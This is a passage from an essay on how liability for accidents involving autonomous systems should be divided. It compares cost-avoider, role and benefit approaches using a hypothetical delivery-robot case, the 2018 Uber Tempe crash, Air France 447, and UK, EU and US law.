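Hand's formula gives three different answers here, all arithmetically correct, depending on what the court assumes about the companies' precautions. If the court takes the other companies' behaviour as it actually was when judging each company, only the developer is negligent, because neither better brakes nor a proper load would have helped on its own. If each company may assume the others are careful, no single precaution makes any difference and nobody is negligent. If the court starts from the cheapest plan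 that would have prevented the accident, which was for the maker and the courier firm to spend $50,000 and the developer to spend nothing, the maker and the courier firm are negligent and the developer is not.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed looking for the cheapest cost avoider, the party or parties that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), he and Jon Hirschoff compare this approach with Hand's formula, which requires a judge to decide whether a precaution was worth its cost. They prefer a test in which the judge decides only which party was in the best position to weigh the costs and act on the answer. That party pays for the accident even if it was not careless, so it has a reason to look for any precaution that costs less than the accidents it would prevent.

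The test can clash with ordinary ideas of fault. The Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider* gives the example of a factory that pollutes the air around a house. If it would be cheaper for the household to move than for the factory to clean up, the household may have to bear the cost, even though it was bothering nobody. A pedestrian injured by a robot could likewise have to bear the cost of her injury if she could have avoided the robot by looking up.

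If we set the pedestrian aside, the cheapest avoider in the robot accident is the maker and the courier firm together, so they would owe the whole $1,000,000 between them and the developer would owe nothing. This is nearly the reverse of the causal approach, under which the developer pays the most by every measure and $667,000 by the Shapley value.

If the aim is prevention, each party's share of the bill has to be large enough to make its precaution worth taking. Better brakes would cost the maker $40,000, so it has a reason to install them only if it bears more than 20% of the $200,000 expected loss. The courier firm's precaution costs $10,000, so its share has to be above 5%. The maker could therefore owe anything from just over $200,000 to just under $950,000 of the $1 million bill, with the courier firm owing the rest, and both would still have a reason to be careful. The economic argument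 doesn't determine which split within that range to use. An equal split would work, and so would one that followed the court's findings of fault.

Even these incentives work only if each company expects the other to do its part. A maker that expects overloading gains nothing by fitting better brakes. *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability* (2024), an article on responsibility for global poverty and environmental damage, notes that people's capacity to help may be much easier to identify than their contribution to a problem or their benefit from it, but that a coordination problem remains. In the robot case, coordinating might involve agreeing on a weight limit and checking that loaders keep to it. If that cost more than $40,000, the developer would become the cheapest avoider and would owe $1,000,000 instead of nothing. Because a small error in an estimate can shift the whole loss,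 the rule is hard to defend as a way of setting shares, even if it is a reasonable guide to where safety money should go.

### Control on paper

Both versions assume we can tell what each party was able to do. In practice, people often look instead at who was officially in charge. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish 2019) argues that this misleads them when machines do most of the work. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

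One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, so the autopilot returned control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. In theory they had enough height and time to recover by pointing the nose down. But the angle soon became so steep that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Neither pilot could feel through his own controls what the other was doing.

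Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft. American news coverage still concentrated on the pilots. Aviation rules encourage this focus, since US regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, no matter how much of the flying the software does.

Elish does not think this happens after every accident. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Its operators could not know anything was wrong unless patients complained of pain, and by the time the public heard of the overdoses, months of inquiries had already implicated the manufacturer. Elish also does not deny that operators make mistakes. She writes about how the public assigns blame, not about legal liability, and we cannot use the concept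 to determine how much control an operator had. For that we need an accident with a detailed record.

### The crash in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 left such a record. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour under computer control, and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down.

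| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object partly in the lane | Still looking down |
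| 1.2 | Identifies an imminent collision and holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the driver takes over | Starts to steer left |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict her path. Its design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers told investigators that they encountered such pedestrians.

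Two decisions about braking then removed what might have been a last chance to avoid or soften the collision. Uber's engineers had programmed the one-second delay to prevent violent braking for false alarms. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision, not to soften one. Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the computer was driving, because the two systems' radars might interfere and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the accident with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Assuming that the sensors worked perfectly, its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

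That left the driver to prevent the crash. Until a few months earlier, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, since she had been looking at her phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to guard against their inattention as contributing factors, followed by Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. The board does not assign fault or blame, so this order is not a ranking of fault, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

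In March 2019 the county attorney wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, and gave no further explanation, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). In the same letter, the attorney recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further (Shepardson and Somerville, 2019, *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash*). Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for sending her out without a second employee (NHPR, 2023, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*).

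### What share the safety driver deserves

If capacity means authority to intervene, the safety driver bears nearly all the responsibility. She sat at the wheel and could have braked at any time, and the prosecutor told the judge that she had "one job and one job only". In the last 1.2 seconds, nobody else could have done anything, but only because Uber had designed the system to leave emergencies to her. If we measure capacity at the last moment, a company can reduce its own share of responsibility by removing its machine's ability to stop. A sensible rule has to account for who could have arranged things differently earlier.

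Capacity might instead mean what a person in her seat could physically have done. The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. On the NTSB's figures, though, an attentive driver would not have had to respond instantly. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact. From there, Herzberg was clearly visible under the streetlights, and the car could have stopped in time if the driver had braked hard within the next 1.9 seconds. Considering the road layout, sight distance and lighting, the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond.

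This is the strongest evidence against treating Vasquez as only a crumple zone, and it supports giving her a substantial share of responsibility. It does not establish the size of that share, because she was not the only one who could have prevented the death. Volvo's braking would probably have prevented it too, and a second employee might have. If several parties could each have prevented a harm alone, each had full capacity to prevent it, so capacity gives no way to divide responsibility among them.

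A more realistic measure would also consider whether people can stay attentive for hours while a machine drives. The NTSB reviewed research from aviation, air traffic control and industrial monitoring and concluded that "humans are very poor at this task". People also become less attentive as the machine improves, because an operator who almost never sees a failure stops looking for one. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber's occasional checks in the year before the crash had caught 18 other drivers breaking its phone policy, which suggests that the problem was not unique to her.

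On this measure her share is smaller, but she still has one. Records show that her phone was streaming a television programme for the whole trip. NHPR reported that her lawyers said the programme was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at work messages on another. According to the NTSB, her personal phone was by the console, where she was looking. If the board is right, she was distracted by something she had chosen to watch, rather than just drifting off as anybody might, and she could easily have left the phone in her bag.

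That last point is not enough to make her the cheapest cost avoider, because a policy has to work across thousands of trips, and relying on every driver's constant attention is expensive at that scale. The same reasoning could even pick out Herzberg, who was 380 feet from a crosswalk, although the NTSB thought that drugs had possibly impaired her judgment. Uber appears to have been best placed to compare the costs and act, which is Calabresi and Hirschoff's test. It had the recordings, set the staffing levels and decided which brakes would work. When it resumed testing nine months later, it put two people in each car, left Volvo's emergency braking on and installed cameras that sent an alert when a driver looked away for several seconds. Uber's own simulation showed that its revised software would have braked more than four seconds before the original impact.

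This seems the best reading of capacity, because it is based on the decisions that determined what everyone else could do. It would assign most of the responsibility to Uber and a smaller but real share to Vasquez, almost the opposite of what the criminal courts did. A judge still could not use it to decide whether her share was 10% or 30%.

### Supervisors, models and agents

The Tempe driver at least had a few seconds to react. Porter and colleagues' objection to expecting instantaneous takeovers also applies to anyone supervising a software agent that can finish a transaction before a person can read it. Adding an approval button may not help much. Elish describes a 2015 Tesla proposal in which the car would choose when to change lanes and the driver would take responsibility for each change by confirming it with the turn signal. A clerk who has to approve hundreds of an agent's payments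 a day is in a similar position, unless he has the time and information to refuse some of them. Google decided that it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control of its self-driving cars back to a person in difficult moments, and stopped designing cars that relied on such handovers.

With general-purpose AI models, several companies have the power to prevent harm. In the Law Commission's medical case, the hospital nominally had complete control because it could have switched off the diagnostic system. But doing so would have deprived other patients of whatever good the system did, and that loss counts against the precaution. The firms that built the system could have improved the diagnosis without giving up those benefits, if they had known how it was going wrong.

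Which party can best prevent the harm may therefore depend on the fault. If a model makes the same mistake for every customer, its developer can correct it once, which is probably cheaper than having each customer guard against it. If the mistake matters only because of how one hospital works, that hospital is more likely than the developer to notice it. A supplier that withholds what it knows about risks, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* warns that some may, takes away its customers' chance to prevent the harm, so it ought to bear more of the responsibility.

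Focusing only on whoever could prevent a harm most cheaply is also dangerous. Yazdanpanah and colleagues point out that a system is fragile if only one agent can correct a given error, because nobody can help when that agent fails. They suggest giving at least two agents the task, though this is less efficient. Uber took the cheaper option and relied on a single safety driver. A rule that held only the cheapest avoider liable would discourage adding a second agent. If only the maker and the courier firm are liable for the robot, the developer has no financial reason to fix its software, and a single overloaded trip with weak brakes can injure somebody.

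### Paying for being able to help

Dividing responsibility by capacity may also penalise people for becoming able to prevent harm. Suppose the courier firm had spent $20,000 on a control room from which staff could stop any robot, but on the day of the accident they failed to notice the pedestrian. Stopping the robot would have cost nothing at that point, so the firm would look like the cheapest avoider by a wide margin and could owe the full $1,000,000. A rival without a control room could truthfully say that it had no way to intervene, so dividing responsibility this way would discourage courier firms from building control rooms.

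The answer is to measure capacity from before the firms chose whether to have a control room. The rival could also have had one for $20,000, which was less than any other way of preventing the accident, so it should be just as responsible for never acquiring the ability as the first firm is for failing to use it. This approach also avoids the perverse result that Uber would have been better off without its driver-facing cameras, provided that a careful company in its position would have installed them.

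The objection is harder to answer when applied to Miller's principle, which concerns the ability to put things right afterwards. The courier firm made the most profit from the robot but is insolvent. If the companies paid according to their present ability to compensate the pedestrian, the developer and the maker would pay everything, partly because they had managed their money better. In a later book, as Dzah summarises it in a thesis, Miller weighed capacity together with five other factors: causal responsibility, moral responsibility, outcome responsibility, benefit and community. In *Ranking Agents of Justice*, an article on when companies should act to remedy injustice, Williams also finds it too simple to pick out responsible parties by capacity alone.

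Measuring from an earlier point also makes the list of candidates very long. Many people and organisations could have acquired the power to prevent the robot accident. A university laboratory could have tested the software, and a stranger could have learned to recognise an overloaded robot. A bystander who saw the accident coming could have shouted a warning at no cost, which would make her the cheapest avoider. Yet hardly anyone would make her pay damages, because keeping the robot safe was not her job.

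## Dividing by role

On the role view, people are responsible for the duties attached to their positions. A law, a contract or an employer sets these duties before anything goes wrong, and after an accident, whoever held the position answers for any duties they failed to carry out. A bystander who fails to shout a warning about a robot is not responsible on this view, because they have no job that involves it.

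The main advantage of dividing responsibility by role is that everyone knows in advance what they are responsible for. A company can train staff, buy insurance and set prices accordingly, and an injured person knows whom to approach. Nobody has to reconstruct a chain of causes first. Under the Shapley value, the maker's share depended on how the courier firm had loaded the robot. The maker's duty to fit sound brakes, by contrast, does not depend on whether the robot was overloaded or whether the accident would have happened anyway.

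### Hart's sea captain

H. L. A. Hart described role responsibility in a 1967 article, reprinted in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). On his account, it belongs to anyone whose place in an organisation carries specific duties, either to look after other people or to further the organisation's aims. His example is a ship's captain who is responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew, gets drunk every night of the voyage and loses the ship. The captain had this responsibility from the day he took command, and would have had it even if the ship had arrived safely.

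Hart counted only some duties as responsibilities. A soldier who has to keep the camp tidy for a general's visit is responsible for its tidiness, but a soldier told to pick up one piece of paper merely has a duty to pick it up. The first soldier has what Hart called a sphere of responsibility, which demands care and attention over a period of time. The distinction is useful for autonomous systems because they go wrong in ways that no list of instructions covers. A clerk whose job is to keep a software agent's spending under control has to deal with problems nobody foresaw, while a clerk told to press a button after each purchase only has to press the button.

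Scholars differ on how much a role can fairly demand. The legal scholar Peter Cane, in *Role Responsibility* (2016), argues that responsibility in public institutions rests on authority and power, not on physical or mental capacity, so someone in such a role may do their best and still fall short. Porter and colleagues are more protective of the individual. They hold that a duty should be achievable, clearly stated, suited to the context and compatible with the person's other duties. On their view, a manager should not tell an engineer to deliver a product on time if that conflicts with the engineer's duty to make it safe.

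The loader in the robot case had no time to weigh the cargo, so a duty to check its weight would fail Porter and colleagues' test. Cane's view seems to fit the courier firm better, since the firm could have hired more loaders or accepted fewer deliveries. A company that takes on a role can usually change the conditions in which its staff perform it, which is a good reason to hold it to a stricter standard than them.

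### Three roles for a self-driving vehicle

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* applies the role view to driving. The government may authorise a vehicle only if it can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it or watching the road ready to step in. Each authorised vehicle must at all times have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company or person with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet that standard. A public register records the entity's name.

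On some journeys, nobody on board will be expected to take over. A *licensed operator* oversees these journeys and has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. Both the entity and the operator should be of good repute and good financial standing, which would have ruled out the insolvent courier firm if regulators had noticed its difficulties in time.

A traffic infraction by an authorised vehicle is enough for the government to suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Officials may investigate the cause, but they do not first have to decide whose component was at fault.

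The remaining role is for a person in the vehicle who could take control but is not driving. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls this person the *user-in-charge* and gives them immunity from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself. They keep a driver's other duties, such as being fit to drive. They also commit an offence if they use a vehicle whose dangerous condition would have been obvious to a careful user.

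If the vehicle asks the user-in-charge to take over, the immunity lasts until the end of a transition period, which must be long enough for the person to prepare and take control. If they do nothing, the vehicle must still deal with the situation safely, and if it fails to, they keep their immunity for what results. The Act therefore avoids the instant takeover that Porter and colleagues consider unfair. The immunity does not cover someone who tampers with the equipment to make the vehicle drive itself where it is not authorised to.

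These rules would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in the Tempe crash. Her job was to watch the road and intervene, so the car was not travelling autonomously by the Act's definition, and she would have had an ordinary driver's liability. The Act gives immunity to people who are allowed to stop paying attention, but not to those who must monitor a machine for hours and are likely to fail at it.

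Much of the Act, including the parts on authorisation and licensing, was not yet in force on 11 June 2026. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, and the government was consulting on a draft until 9 September, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). Without an authorised vehicle there can be no user-in-charge, so the immunity did not yet protect anyone.

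Some other provisions have taken effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* records that the offences of tampering with a vehicle and fitting unsuitable parts have covered software since 1 January 2026. Simmons & Simmons report that a permit scheme for automated taxi and bus services began on 15 May. From 7 January 2027, companies will not be allowed to market a vehicle as "self-driving" unless the government has listed or authorised it as such. This rule supports the division of roles, since a driver who wrongly believes the car is in charge is unlikely to carry out a driver's duties.

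London's first robotaxi service, which runs on Uber's network with technology from the British company Wayve, did not use the permit scheme. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the cars are licensed as private hire vehicles, so the law requires a human driver. That driver is in much the same legal position as Vasquez was.

### Providers and deployers

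The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines roles for AI in general. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A *deployer* uses the system for professional purposes.

The Act's heaviest duties concern systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applicants, and these duties do not apply yet. Providers will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation, show that the system meets the rules before selling it, and monitor it afterwards. Deployers will have to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A deployer with reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed will have to stop using it and tell the provider.

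A deployer can also become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it when assessing the system and it either affects compliance with the rules or changes the system's intended purpose. For example, a recruitment agency that adapts a general-purpose chatbot to rank candidates becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider is then no longer the provider of that particular system, but it generally has to give the agency the information and technical access needed to comply.

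Regulators enforce the AI Act and can impose fines, but a victim who wants compensation has to use national law or the EU Product Liability Directive. The Act's list of duties can still make her claim easier, because it gives a court a standard for judging each company.

In the robot accident, all three companies failed in the duties of their roles. But a court can't divide the $1,000,000 on this basis alone, because each company breached the whole of its own duty and none of the duties sets the percentage a company must pay.

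### Making one role pay first

The law can make whoever holds a particular role pay the victim, regardless of who was at fault. Lawyers call this *channelling*. In Great Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 channels claims to motor insurers. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the injured person, who does not have to prove that anybody was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then claim the money back from anyone who would have been liable to the victim, such as the vehicle's manufacturer.

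The victim's own carelessness can still reduce the payment. The insurer owes nothing to a person in charge of the vehicle if the accident was wholly due to that person's negligence in letting it drive itself when this was inappropriate.

International conventions from the 1960s go further for nuclear power. The operator of a plant is liable for nuclear damage without proof of fault, and must hold insurance or other financial security. Victims cannot sue the company that supplied a faulty valve. The operator can usually recover what it pays from that company only if their contract allows it. Without this protection, every supplier would have needed insurance against the same catastrophe, and some would probably have refused to sell parts. India's 2010 liability law gave operators a wider right to recover from suppliers of defective equipment, and foreign reactor manufacturers were reluctant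 to do business there.

The British insurer settles with the victim first and then disputes how liability should be divided, while the nuclear operator normally bears all the liability.

Suppose the law channelled claims about delivery robots to their makers. The maker would pay the pedestrian $1,000,000. If it could then recover from the others according to the court's findings of fault, the developer would owe it $200,000 and the courier firm $500,000. The courier firm cannot pay, so the maker would lose $800,000, although the court found it only 30% at fault. Under the nuclear rule, the maker would lose the full $1,000,000 if its contracts gave it no right of recovery.

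| Rule | Pedestrian receives | Developer pays | Maker pays | Courier firm pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker pays first, then recovers by fault | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 | $0 |
| Maker pays and cannot recover | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Courier firm pays, without insurance | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The last row shows why channelling rules usually come with compulsory insurance. Such a rule might place liability on the courier firm because, in running a fleet of robots, it resembles a nuclear operator more than the maker does. If the pedestrian could claim only from that firm, and it was uninsured and insolvent, she would get nothing, even though two solvent companies had contributed to her injury.

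The maker may well complain that $800,000 is unfair. Its best response is to act before the accident. Knowing that it will have to pay first, it can raise its prices, require couriers to carry insurance, or fit a sensor that stops an overloaded robot from moving. Channelling therefore gives the maker a reason to supervise the other companies, which is useful if it can do so. The developer's incentives depend on the right of recovery. If the maker cannot recover anything, the developer can leave its software unchanged and pay no damages.

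Recovery also brings back the inquiry into causes and fault that fixed roles were supposed to avoid. The maker and the developer could spend years arguing about brakes and software, but the pedestrian would already have her money. For her, this is probably the most important advantage of channelling over the other rules for dividing damages.

### Proposals in the US Congress

Legislators in the United States disagree about which role should carry liability. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, which would place liability mainly on developers. According to *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, by the law firm Leake & Andersson, people could sue a developer for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or defects that made the system unreasonably dangerous when it was deployed. The bill adapts ordinary product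 liability by replacing references to manufacturing with references to the process that produced the system. A deployer could become liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it, much as a deployer can become a provider in the EU. Congress has not enacted the bill.

The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and had a discussion draft by 4 December (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the newsletter *Transformer*, 2026). The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A developer presumably could not avoid liability by showing that nobody had told the model to take the action. The draft has one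 Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

Other proposals distribute the burden differently:

- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft, would place a duty of care on both developers and deployers, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).
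- Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed enough about how they train and specify their models, as VentureBeat (2025) reported.

Neither the RISE Act nor the AI LEAD Act is law. The RISE Act would leave more of the risk with the professionals who use AI, while the AI LEAD Act would leave more of it with the companies that build AI. Both assign responsibility by role, so a legislator needs some reason beyond the role view to prefer one, such as which group can best prevent harm or afford insurance.

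### When one firm changes another's model

Fixed roles work best when each company does one job. In the Law Commission's medical case, a contractor fine-tuned another company's model and sold the result to a hospital. It is unclear whether the original company is still responsible for how the model behaves.

The EU divides the duties between the provider of the system and the provider of the underlying model. The contractor is the provider of the diagnostic system because it put that system on the market. The original company normally remains the provider of the general-purpose model. Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, a company that modifies such a model becomes a model provider itself if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original.

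Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much a modification matters. Researchers have undone much of a model's safety training with a small amount of fine-tuning, using far less than a third of the original computation. A contractor could therefore make a model much more dangerous without taking on a model provider's duties. The contractor would still have a system provider's duties if it sold a high-risk product, but not every product that can cause harm is classified as high-risk.

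The usual defence of such thresholds, that companies can tell in advance which side they are on, is fair for rules about who files paperwork. It is less convincing for damages, because a little extra training could shift a whole loss from one company to another. A better rule would let the roles overlap, making the original developer liable for faults already in the model and the contractor liable for what it changed or should have tested. Courts would then have to find out where the fault came from, so the rule would lose some of the simplicity that makes dividing by role attractive.

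### Pushing liability onto the weaker party

Companies can also rearrange responsibility by contract. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover somebody else's losses, and a large supplier may be able to insist on one from a small customer. Suppose the courier firm had been solvent, but had promised to indemnify the developer and the maker against all claims from accidents. The court found those two companies together 50% at fault, so the indemnity would move $500,000 of the damages to the courier firm. The firm would then pay the whole $1,000,000, even though it had no say over the software or the brakes.

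English law gives businesses considerable freedom to agree which of them will bear the cost of harm to others. In *Thompson v T. Lohan (Plant Hire) Ltd* (1987), a company hired out an excavator with a driver, whose negligence killed a man at a quarry. The man's widow recovered damages from the company. The Court of Appeal let the company recover that money from the business that had hired the excavator, because their contract made the hirer responsible for the driver. The court accepted the clause partly because it did not reduce the widow's compensation.

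This approach protects victims and leaves businesses to protect themselves, which has some merit. The courier firm might accept the indemnity in return for cheaper robots, and it may know more than the developer about the streets where they will run. But a firm that signs standard terms because every supplier uses them has not really agreed to a price for the risk. It may also be unable to pay. The courier firm in our case is insolvent, so the indemnity would be worthless.

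Legislators can limit such terms without banning them. The AI LEAD Act would restrict developers' use of contracts to waive rights or unreasonably limit their own liability. Legislators could also make an indemnity enforceable only if the party giving it has insurance and is able to reduce the risk. Companies could then still transfer risk by contract, but it would be harder for a developer to treat a customer's promise to cover the damage as a reason to take less care with its own software.

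### Doing the job and still doing wrong

Suppose an engineer at the robot's developer is responsible only for the route planner. While testing it, she notices that the robot often fails to detect pedestrians at dusk. Another team handles detection, so she says nothing. She has done everything her role required, but most of us would blame her because she knew that people were in danger and could have warned her colleagues with a short message.

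A defender of roles can reply that the engineer's employer described her role badly, and should have included a duty to report dangers outside her own area, as many professional codes do. The EU similarly requires deployers to stop using a dangerous system even if they have followed the instructions. But we would blame the engineer even if nobody had written such a duty down. Porter and colleagues recognise a general moral duty not to harm others unjustifiably, and in some circumstances to help them, which people do not lose by accepting a job. Roles seem to add to the duties everybody already has.

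Conversely, a role can be a good reason to make someone pay without being a reason to blame them. A motor insurer pays for accidents it did nothing to cause because it agreed to do so in return for a premium, and nobody blames it for those accidents.

### Programmers and criminal responsibility

Responsibility is hardest to divide by role in criminal law, because a conviction expresses blame. The Asser Institute (2022), a research centre in The Hague, summarises work by its researcher Marta Bo on whether programmers could be criminally responsible for harm caused by self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Her argument starts from programmers' role in partly deciding how traffic law is built into a car's behaviour. These decisions continue to affect what the car does long after someone else has started using it. Bo suggests that programmers may therefore have meaningful control even while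 an end-user is operating the car.

On Bo's account, programmers could be criminally responsible if they were able to understand and foresee the risk that somebody would commit a crime with the technology. Their role alone does not make them guilty, because criminal responsibility also requires serious harm and a culpable state of mind. She regards it as a last resort, partly because too many prosecutions could hold back technology that might reduce road deaths. The Asser Institute lists civil and product liability among the alternatives that may often be more suitable.

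In a large team, it is hard to find a person who meets these conditions. The Asser Institute mentions that about 170 people once worked on Google's self-driving technology, and the robot's developer has 200 engineers. One of those engineers might have approved the detection software after seeing that it missed pedestrians, while another might have written only the battery display. They could have the same job title, but only the first would be a plausible defendant. A prosecutor would have to find out what each person decided and knew, which the role view was meant to make unnecessary.

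Division of labour can also provide an excuse. The Uber engineers who programmed the one-second delay in braking had control over it in Bo's sense. They could say they did not foresee a death because handling emergencies was the safety driver's job. But relying on the safety driver was reasonable only if a person could do that job, which the NTSB's findings make doubtful.

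## Dividing by benefit

A company can fulfil every duty of its role and still make money from a machine that sometimes injures people. On the benefit view, the company should pay for those injuries even if it was not at fault, because otherwise it keeps the gains from a risky activity while strangers bear part of the cost. In the robot accident, the companies earned money from delivery robots and the pedestrian did not. The companies could also have predicted that if enough robots used the pavements, some would hit people.

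Lawyers express this idea in the Latin maxim *cuius commoda, eius et incommoda*, meaning that whoever has the advantages also has the burdens. It derives from the reverse principle, stated by the jurist Paul in the emperor Justinian's *Digest*, that it is natural for the advantages of a thing to go to whoever will bear its disadvantages. Modern lawyers use the maxim's idea to justify strict liability for dangerous activities such as flying aircraft. As Buiten and colleagues explain, the usual reason for making people pay without fault is that they created the risk and also gained economically from it.

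### The fairness argument for enterprise liability

*The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability* (Keating 1997) defends making a business pay for the accidents characteristic of its activity, including those that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. Economists usually defend this rule as a way to prevent accidents or insure against them, but Keating thinks it is also fairer. An accident can wreck a victim's life even if the risk was reasonable. If the business can spread the cost among everyone who gains from the activity, each of them loses a little, and it is hard to justify leaving the whole loss with the victim. In his view, the business does nothing wrong by taking the risk, but it acts unreasonably if it then refuses to pay.

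The argument depends on scale. If a man breaking up a dogfight accidentally hits a bystander with his stick, making him pay regardless of fault only moves a heavy loss from one unlucky person to another. But a company that fills millions of bottles can predict that a few will burst and include the cost in its prices. A company operating a fleet of delivery robots is more like the bottler. Insurance can spread the cost in the same way for small firms if enough of them buy it.

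Customers benefit too. In *Lubin v. Iowa City* (1964), a water utility left its pipes in the ground until they broke, which saved it the cost of inspections. The court held the utility liable for the damage without proof of negligence, partly because the utility could pass the cost on to its customers, "the true beneficiaries of this practice". The philosopher Robert Nozick similarly thought the costs of airport noise should fall on airports, airlines and ultimately passengers.

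This is a strong argument for moving the loss from the pedestrian to the robot business, but a much weaker one about how the three companies should divide it. Keating calls his principle "burden-benefit proportionality", and the philosopher Joel Feinberg described a principle on which people bear accidental losses according to how much they benefit. But if the companies can all pass their costs on to the same customers, the loss may be spread in much the same way whichever company pays first.

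### Benefiting from a wrong

Moral philosophers discuss a different principle, usually called the *beneficiary-pays principle*. Daniel Butt, one of its main defenders, argues that people who benefit from someone else's wrongdoing, even involuntarily, can acquire a duty to help put its effects right. In a case adapted from his work, your neighbour pays $2,000 for a new driveway, but an enemy of his swaps the numbers on your two houses, so the contractor paves your driveway instead. The enemy then disappears. You had been saving for a new driveway, but you believe the paving was a gift and spend the money on a holiday. Butt suggests that you owe your neighbour whatever you would have been willing to pay for the driveway.

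The philosophers Barry and Wiens, in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, argue that benefiting from a wrong is not enough by itself to create a special duty to its victims. If a thief gives Susan a stolen car, she has to return it, even if she knew nothing about the theft. But suppose two people run into a café to escape a terrorist bomb, meet there, and later start a lucrative business together. They have gained from the bombing, yet they seem to have no special duty to its victims.

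Barry and Wiens argue that the difference depends on whether keeping the benefit *sustains* the wrongful harm. It does if the victim has an unresolved claim to the thing itself or its value, as the car's owner does, or if the benefit came from a practice that violated the victim's claims, as when men win promotion in a firm that holds women back. Once someone has fully compensated the victim, an innocent beneficiary owes her nothing more, but a third party who paid the compensation may have a claim against the beneficiary.

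The clinic that treats the injured pedestrian benefits from the accident, and so does a rival courier that picks up the insolvent firm's customers. She has no claim to anything either of them has, so on Barry and Wiens's account neither owes her anything. The robot companies, by contrast, profited from running robots, not from hitting her. The case for charging them in proportion to those profits therefore has to rest on Keating's kind of argument, which requires no wrongdoing, rather than Butt's.

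### What the robot companies would pay

The three companies' profits from the robot total $1,000,000, which happens to equal the pedestrian's loss. If they divided the damages in proportion to profit, each would owe exactly what it had earned: $100,000 for the developer, $300,000 for the maker and $600,000 for the courier firm. The developer would pay the least, although it paid the most under every causal measure.

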